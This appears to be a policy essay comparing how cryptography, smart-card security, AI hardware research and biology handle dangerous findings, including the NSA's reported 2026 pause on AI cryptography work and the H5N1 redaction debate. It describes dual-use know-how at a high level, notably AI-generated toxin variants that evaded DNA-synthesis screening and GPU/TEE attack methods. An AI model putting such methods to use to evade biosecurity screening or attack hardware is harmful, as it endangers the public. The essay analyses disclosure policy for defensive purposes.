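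Outsiders benefit much less from the arrangement. A cardholder can read that a product resists attackers with high attack potential, but not which attacks the laboratory tried. A university team normally has no access to the group's knowledge, so it may spend a year rediscovering an attack that members have already discussed. It may also find a new attack and have no part in rating it. The teams that broke MIFARE Classic and Megamos Crypto were both outsiders, and companies took both to court.

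Secrecy may also leave evaluators unaware of their own mistakes. In 2024 Thomas Roche of the French security company NinjaLab extracted a signing key from a certified Infineon chip used in YubiKeys, small devices for logging in to accounts. The attack worked because one step in the chip's calculation varied in how long it took, a type of weakness Kocher had described in 1996. Roche wrote that the flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 evaluations at the highest level. Owners could not update the affected YubiKeys. The attack required laboratory equipment and physical access, so certification had probably still kept out weaker attackers. But the evaluations took place inside the same closed community, so they provided less independent checking than their number suggests.

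The system also depends on buyers who insist on certificates. Payment companies require them, and card makers pay for testing because they could not sell to banks without it. Evaluation is expensive, takes months and applies to a particular version of a product. If buyers don't require it, a maker can skip it and avoid the expense and any unfavorable results.

A common scale can work with a public catalogue. PSA Certified (2024), a certification scheme for chips in connected devices, publishes its list of attack methods, including Rowhammer and the probing of external memory. The December 2025 edition (PSA Certified, 2025) scores time, expertise, knowledge, access and equipment in much the same way. Attackers can use a public catalogue to find methods to try, but it usually contains general techniques rather than a working attack on one product. Small manufacturers and students can also use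 it to check whether somebody has already considered an idea.

### Cryptography's dispute with the government

Until the 1970s, most serious research on codes in the United States took place inside the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. Researchers at universities and companies then began to publish their own. In 1977 an NSA employee, writing as a private citizen, warned the organisers of academic conferences that discussing cryptography with foreigners might break arms-export rules, but the researchers went ahead.

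The following year, the US Patent Office imposed secrecy orders on two privately developed encryption devices. George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, had designed one, and Carl Nicolai and other inventors in Seattle had designed the other, a scrambler for voice calls. The orders barred the inventors from discussing their devices, and violators could face fines and prison. Both cases caused protests, and the government lifted the orders within the year. The law applied only to patent applications, so it could not stop a mathematician from publishing a result without trying to patent it.

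The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then sought an agreement with the universities. In 1981 a study group of the American Council on Education recommended that researchers voluntarily send the NSA their cryptography papers before publication. The agency would suggest changes and explain them as far as it could, but authors could still publish without making them. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he thought even voluntary review would harm research.

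Voluntary review could delay a paper's publication but not prevent it, because any reviewer or colleague who had read the paper could make it public. In 1989 Xerox sent the NSA a paper on two new ciphers by Ralph Merkle, a Xerox researcher, and withheld it when the agency objected. A copy reached John Gilmore, a programmer and privacy campaigner, who posted it on an internet discussion group.

Mathematical discoveries have stayed secret for very different lengths of time. A mathematician at the British agency GCHQ worked out the essentials of RSA in 1973, and three academics rediscovered it four years later. IBM and the NSA knew in 1974 about differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of attacking ciphers, and kept it secret until Biham and Shamir published it around 1990. During those 16 years, IBM could sell a cipher it had designed to resist the attack, while other designers built ciphers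 without knowing the attack existed.

Open publication prevailed mainly because commerce came to depend on encryption. Banks and software companies wanted ciphers that customers abroad would trust, and those customers had little reason to trust an algorithm that only the US government had examined. Public attempts to break a cipher gave them better evidence that it was secure. Castro (2026), in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, gives two later examples of hidden weaknesses in government designs. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would have let the authorities recover users' keys, and the computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious weakness in it. The NSA's influence also weakened Dual_EC_DRBG, a standard for generating keys, which the US standards body, NIST, withdrew after Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks.

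These cases show that outside scrutiny improves designs and that an agency that breaks codes has a conflict of interest when it reviews them. They are weaker evidence about publishing attacks, because the arguments the government lost were mostly about publishing ciphers, and publishing a new cipher does not help anyone break into an existing system.

### The NSA and the AI companies in late 2026

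AI shifted the dispute towards attacks. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government about faster progress than expected on mathematics relevant to breaking encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. On 2 December 2026, US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. According to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. The NSA urged operators of sensitive government networks to move immediately to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers.

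The next day, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. Further work would go to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency, according to Faisal's summary, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (2026). Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, added that Google had paused too. Its anonymous sources said that the NSA was considering security clearances for such research and a right to see significant findings first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements. On 8 December the NSA disputed reports that it had requested a pause, according to Barrett's *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (2026).

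Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) wrote in a joint statement on 5 December that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some widely used cryptography. They said they had promptly told the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They also promised stronger safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and both companies plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027.

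Anthropic had treated another set of results differently. On 30 November it published papers on lattice problems, the mathematics behind several post-quantum standards. Goldwasser (2026) explains in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that the new attack would need quantum computing resources of "astronomical proportions" to threaten deployed systems. Publishing this attack made sense because nobody can carry it out and designers can use it to choose safer parameters. It also made sense to hold back an attack that might soon be practical.

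Neither the companies nor the government named the affected standards, and Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, describes the speculation that followed, including rumours that RSA was completely broken. Faisal cites a Financial Times report that the findings did not compromise RSA-2048, a common version. As with Bellcore in 1996, the public learned that something was wrong but not how serious it was. A list of affected standards would help operators decide which systems to replace first, but it would also show rivals where to look. Chainguard's discovery during the PHP2Shell embargo suggests that such a hint can be useful to someone with a capable model.

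Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, supports careful disclosure when defenders need time to respond. She objects to slowing the research itself, because nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. She also co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products, as the article discloses. Her distinction is useful because people who withhold a method can still use what they know to advise everyone else, which they couldn't do if nobody had looked for the weakness.

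The distinction is less clear when findings can be stolen. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China might take the companies' work and use it to break encryption. A short pause while a company improves its security could be reasonable, since a discovery that nobody has made cannot leak, but the pause becomes harder to defend as it goes on. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic had lost nearly two months and cited estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind. If that gap also applied to cryptography, the pause would have used up about two-thirds of the lead.

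Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued in a podcast that the government was right to decide who sees such work, given its strong interest in encryption. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research anyway. Both may be right. The government has a good claim to an early warning because it runs many of the systems at risk. But the NSA might want to use the weakness itself, so an exclusive first look should come with a fixed date for telling other defenders.

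### What AI hardware could borrow

Large customers could do for AI chips what Visa and Mondex did for smart cards. A researcher who finds a new GPU attack could show it to several cloud companies at once, and they could bring in the chip and memory makers. NVIDIA has few competitors, so a single buyer has less influence over it than Visa had over card suppliers. But a handful of cloud companies buy a large share of its data-centre products, and they could make resistance to a known attack a condition of their next order.

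Chip makers could also publish attack scores beside their scope statements, but the rating method needs one change for servers. The smart-card tables assume that the attacker has the card, so their access factor counts devices and gives no points for guards or locked doors. The general Common Criteria method includes a "window of opportunity" factor that can account for physical security, so a server in a guarded building would receive a different score from the same server in a stranger's home.

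A private group for sharing attacks would have to admit universities. Academics found most of the recent attacks on GPUs and TEEs, and they need to publish to keep their jobs. Few would join a group that could keep a finding secret indefinitely. Members could instead agree to keep an attack within the group for a fixed period, help the finder test defences, and then let the finder publish.

The countermeasures are harder to transfer to AI hardware than the institutions are. A card performs one short calculation while the customer waits at a till, and hardly anyone notices if protection doubles the work. An AI accelerator performs trillions of multiplications a second, and operators already hesitate over the 10 per cent slowdown from error correction. Splitting every weight into two random pieces would roughly double the multiplications and add further work for steps other than simple multiplication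 and addition. Makers could protect only the parts that handle keys and attestation, but this would not hide the model's weights.

Replacing vulnerable hardware is a bigger obstacle. A bank can mail a new card for a few dollars when the old one expires, whereas the owner of a vulnerable GPU may have to spend thousands. Many cryptographic systems can switch to a new algorithm through a software update, so most users can be protected by the time an embargo ends, even if a full migration takes years. For a chip flaw, the useful deadline for disclosure is the date when the maker finalizes the design of its next product, because after that the next generation may have the same weakness.

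## How biology handled dangerous findings

Biologists have had to ask whether some findings are too dangerous to publish at all, because nobody can recall a virus that has started to spread, whereas a bank can replace a vulnerable card. They have tried removing details from papers, pausing research, refusing to fund it and controlling who may see the data.

### The H5N1 papers

In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, told a conference in Malta that his team had altered the bird flu virus H5N1 so that it could spread between ferrets, as *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* recounts. Researchers use ferrets to study how flu might spread among people. H5N1 had killed many of the people who caught it, but it did not spread easily between people. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin-Madison had reached a similar result with a different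 experiment. The US government had funded both projects. Fouchier sent his paper to the journal Science and Kawaoka his to Nature.

Fouchier called his creation "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", a remark quoted in *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, and alarmed headlines followed. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, reviewed both papers that autumn. In December it unanimously recommended that the journals leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the board thought the benefits to science and public health did not justify the risk of someone making a weapon. Its advice was not binding, but both journals held the papers back, as CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* reported.

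In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed to pause for 60 days any work that made H5N1 more transmissible in mammals, to allow time for discussion. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* describes how they extended the pause and ended it only after a year. The nearest equivalent in computing is the pause in cryptography research that the NSA reportedly requested in 2026, though the flu researchers announced theirs publicly and chose its initial end date themselves.

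The two teams presented new data at a World Health Organization meeting on the papers in February 2012. Afterwards, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication. The teams revised their papers, and the NSABB reviewed the new versions on 29 and 30 March. It unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and voted 12 to 6 in favour of publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some scientific corrections.

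NSABB members disagreed about what a reader could do with Fouchier's paper. According to the board's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority thought the paper would not help anyone cause harm in the near future, because the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. The minority thought they appeared to be both. The majority also expected the results to help health officials watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses. The minority replied that wild viruses might evolve differently and that existing surveillance could not use the information quickly. But even the majority wanted the paper to leave out any information that would let somebody build a virus with both properties.

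The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) accepted the board's advice on 20 April. Nature published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, and Science published Fouchier's in June.

### Why removing the details failed

The board had wanted the missing details to go privately to scientists and health officials with a good reason to see them, but nobody had a system for doing this. Ken Berns, a board member, explained in *One Study, Two Paths* that there was no good international way to share the details and that "no agency was willing to take it on." The experts therefore had to choose between telling everyone and leaving out people who needed to know, including officials in countries where H5N1 was common.

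Export law made private sharing harder. US export rules generally exempt openly published research, so holding back part of a paper can bring that part under government control. The Dutch government went further and treated the paper itself as an export, which meant Fouchier needed an export licence before the journal could publish. CIDRAP's *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies* (2012) reported that the Dutch government was using export-control law to stop him from sending his revised manuscript to Science, even though the US government no longer objected. A team that shares unpublished attack code with colleagues abroad could face similar questions, especially if the code breaks encryption.

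Fouchier had also announced his main result months before the board gave its advice. Removing the methods could not hide that the experiment had worked, which was enough for other laboratories to know it was worth trying. Editors and reviewers had also seen the manuscripts. There is less evidence that the full methods had spread widely, so removing them might still have delayed some people.

The dispute ended without either side persuading the other. According to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, Kawaoka believed the board changed its mind because it better understood the work's value for public health. Berns gave more weight to the failure of redaction. The six members who voted against Fouchier's paper still thought it dangerous. No attack based on either paper is known, but this is weak evidence that publishing them was safe, because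 the critics feared an event that was unlikely in any one year. Two years later, Ehrlich (2014) wrote in *H5N1* that there was still no consensus on how to oversee such research.

Both sides of the board did agree that the government urgently needed a secure way to share sensitive results with selected people. They also agreed that oversight needed to improve, and the majority wrote that it should begin long before a manuscript is ready.

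### US rules since 2012

US policy has since focused more on experiments than on papers. It covers "dual-use research of concern", which others could directly misuse to cause serious harm, and "gain-of-function" research, which gives an organism new or stronger abilities.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| March 2012 | First federal policy on dual-use research of concern in the life sciences |
| 2014 | Policy on oversight by universities and other institutions |
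| 2017 | Guidance on reviewing work with potential pandemic pathogens |
| 2024 | One policy combines the earlier ones |
| May 2025 | Executive Order 14292 suspends federal funding for research that might be dangerous gain-of-function work |
| 20 July 2026 | A new policy replaces the 2024 one and bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research |

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) defines dangerous research by seven outcomes, such as making an organism spread more easily or resist treatment, if the result could seriously harm society. Earlier rules relied on lists of organisms. An independent board must review projects that might produce one of the seven outcomes. Researchers and institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

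The policy does not ban publication, but it suggests that journals consider a stricter review for papers on potentially dangerous work. Researchers may have to warn a publisher before submitting such a paper. Purely computational research remains eligible for funding unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person on the government's list of concerns. The ban does not cover privately funded research, though institutions that receive federal money must report such research if it might be dangerous.

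The policy gives two deadlines for the funding agencies' detailed guidance, 120 days (17 November 2026) in one place and 180 days (16 January 2027) in another. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* gave mid-November as the planned start. It is unclear whether the agencies met that date. The 2025 suspension continues until they have issued the guidance and set up the review board.

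Even some scientists who want stricter oversight dislike the policy's wording. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for tighter controls, thinks the policy could be too loose or too strict in practice. Forty projects suspended in 2025 remain on hold, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. A rule against "dangerous" hardware research would probably have the same problem, because a Rowhammer experiment begins with the same measurements whether the researcher is looking for a weakness or preparing an attack.

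### A flaw in DNA screening

A later case looks much more like a software disclosure. Many companies that make DNA to order for laboratories use software to check whether an order would produce a known toxin or part of a dangerous virus. The software mainly looks for similarity to known sequences. In 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann asked whether AI design tools could rewrite a dangerous protein so that the software would no longer detect it.

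The researchers generated thousands of variants of one toxin, and two large DNA companies found that their screening tools missed these variants. The team then extended the test to 62 toxins and ten viral proteins, producing more than 70,000 variants. It ran several companies' screening tools on these variants, helped the developers improve the tools, and retested them. Nobody made any of the proteins. Instead, the team used a computer model to predict which variants were most likely to work like the originals.

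| Measurement | Share of variants flagged |
|---|---|
| One screening tool before the fix | About 23% |
| Average across tools after the fix | 72% |
| Average after the fix, counting only variants likeliest to keep their function | 97% |

The first two figures come from Ticong (2025), in *'Up to 100%' of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*. One describes a single weak tool and the other an average, so they do not measure the improvement precisely. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, reported the 97 per cent and that some tools had done better than others before the fix. That figure is the most relevant to safety, since a variant that doesn't work is harmless, but it depends on computer predictions of which variants work. Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* says nobody knows whether the variants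 would still function.

Some DNA companies do not screen orders, so the fix does nothing there. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that a newer US policy leaves a similar gap because it applies only to federally funded science. The organization wants Congress to cover other buyers too.

### Fourteen months of secrecy

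Horvitz's team copied its procedure from computer security. It kept the flaw secret until the companies had a fix, and it asked Microsoft's security staff how they handle unknown software flaws.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | Horvitz and Wittmann write a first report, which they share with a few trusted people |
| Within about two weeks | The main screening tools can detect variants of the first toxin |
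| About July 2024 | The team tells the members of the industry's international consortium about the flaw and the wider fix |
| December 2024 | The team releases a preprint that omits sensitive details |
| 2 October 2025 | Science publishes the paper, with more details |

The public therefore waited about 14 months to learn of the flaw, roughly twice as long as the embargo on Meltdown and Spectre. Jacob Beal, who worked on the fix, asked early on whom the team could safely tell. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* explains that anyone with the tools and skill to repeat the work within a few hours was already close enough to include.

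The team also staggered its warnings. A small group worked on the flaw for about ten months before the consortium, which now has more than 40 members, heard about it. By then the consortium's members could install a fix, so a leak would have done less damage.

The team took far longer to decide what to publish than to make the first repair. Wittmann told a Microsoft Research podcast that the decision took between one and a half and nearly two years. Some advisers wanted to publish everything so that other researchers could build defences, while others wanted to release almost nothing. When the team submitted a paper with sensitive parts missing, the reviewers at Science asked for some of them.

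The solution was the kind of system that the NSABB had requested in 2012. The team gave the sensitive material to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation launched in 2024, which decides who may see it. There are three levels of access, in order of how much each could help somebody who wanted to do harm:

- the altered protein sequences
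- the sequences together with the screening results, which show which ones the software missed
- the code that produced them

Applicants state who they are, where they work and what they want the material for. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes confidentiality terms. Tessa Alexanian, IBBIS's technical lead, says the process is meant to let in most people with a good reason, and that anyone refused will be told why and can reply. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, the company gave IBBIS an endowment to run the system permanently. The arrangement also allows material to be released once it is no longer dangerous, and another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes.

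This is better than asking the original researchers to judge strangers by email, as the Grover team did, because researchers change jobs and may not want a rival to check their work. But IBBIS is not completely independent of the study, since Alexanian is one of the paper's authors and Microsoft, which led the research, pays for the system. The number of people who have applied, or the number IBBIS has turned away, would be better evidence of whether the system works than the journal's approval.

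### Warning about mirror life before it exists

In December 2024, Katarzyna Adamala and 37 other scientists published a warning in Science, *Confronting risks of mirror life*, about organisms that nobody could yet make. Many molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and life on Earth consistently uses one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. The scientists feared that immune systems would fail to recognise it and that natural predators could not control it, so it might spread through people, animals and plants. They thought making one would take at least another decade and a great deal of money. Some of them had worked towards making one themselves. They recommended that nobody try unless new evidence showed it would be safe.

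The warning about mirror organisms resembles announcing a new attacker model before anyone can carry out the attack. It drew attention to the idea and might interest someone who had never thought of it. But it also gave the people who could prevent the danger years to act, and the US funding ban of July 2026 names mirror organisms. Scientists still disagree about whether a ban is premature, because mirror molecules, as opposed to whole organisms, may be useful in medicine.

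A hardware researcher could give a similar early warning. Someone who suspected in 2015 that memory-bus equipment would become cheap could have told Intel and AMD without building an interposer, though the companies might have dismissed a prediction more easily than a stolen key. The tools for hardware attacks are also harder to control, because nobody can stop people from buying second-hand logic analysers, whereas a few funders can stop an expensive project to make mirror life.

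### Four differences from AI hardware

| | H5N1 papers | DNA-screening flaw | GPUThor and TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can people undo the harm? | No, once a virus spreads | No, if somebody makes and uses a toxin | Partly: owners can replace keys and reload models but cannot take back stolen data |
| Is there a fix? | No complete one; vaccines and surveillance help | Yes, a software update | Safer settings for GPUs; for TEEs, control over where the machines are |
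| Who could repeat the work? | Specialists with a suitable laboratory | For the computer work, people with expertise and public tools | Skilled programmers with an affected card; for TEE.fail, people who can also fit an interposer |
| Does a trusted body control access? | None did in 2012 | IBBIS | No equivalent; CERT/CC coordinates reports |

The first row shows why biologists accept restrictions for very unlikely events. If publishing a paper added a one-in-100,000 chance of a pandemic that killed 10 million people, the expected number of deaths would be 100. A Rowhammer paper may be far more likely to lead to an attack, but the attack would usually corrupt a model or steal a key.

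The difference in the third row makes restrictions less useful for hardware. When only a few laboratories can repeat an experiment, a funder can contact all of them, but nobody knows who owns every vulnerable GPU. Alexanian noted that biology also has a checkpoint that computing mostly lacks. A design cannot hurt anyone until somebody makes the molecule, and a DNA company can refuse the order. An attacker who has working Rowhammer code and access to a suitable card can run the attack without anyone's permission.

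Security researchers can fairly object that comparing their work with dangerous viruses exaggerates its danger. A weak memory chip is already in customers' machines when a researcher studies it, whereas Fouchier's team made a virus that nobody had found in nature. Computer defenders also face attackers every day and need to know what they may know. James Diggans of the DNA company Twist Bioscience told reporters that "close to zero" people have tried to produce malicious proteins, so secrecy in that field leaves fewer defenders unprepared. The frightening comparison could also help a company persuade a court to stop an embarrassing paper.

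The comparison with biology is about whether defenders can use what they learn, not how many people might die. GPUThor and TEE.fail have no patch, so in this respect they are closer to the H5N1 findings than to an ordinary software bug. Some of the harm is also permanent, because a company cannot recall a copied model or a patient's leaked records.

The objection is convincing against banning hardware research or removing the main findings from papers, but much weaker against controlling access to working attack code while the affected machines are in use. A conference or CERT/CC could run a small version of the IBBIS system. Everyone could see the raw measurements, researchers and operators could request the memory-access patterns, and only people testing defences could get the program that takes over the computer. The system would need money and staff, and would have to accept students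 and small cloud companies as well as famous laboratories. It should release everything once somebody else publishes equivalent code, because the restrictions would then mainly inconvenience honest researchers.
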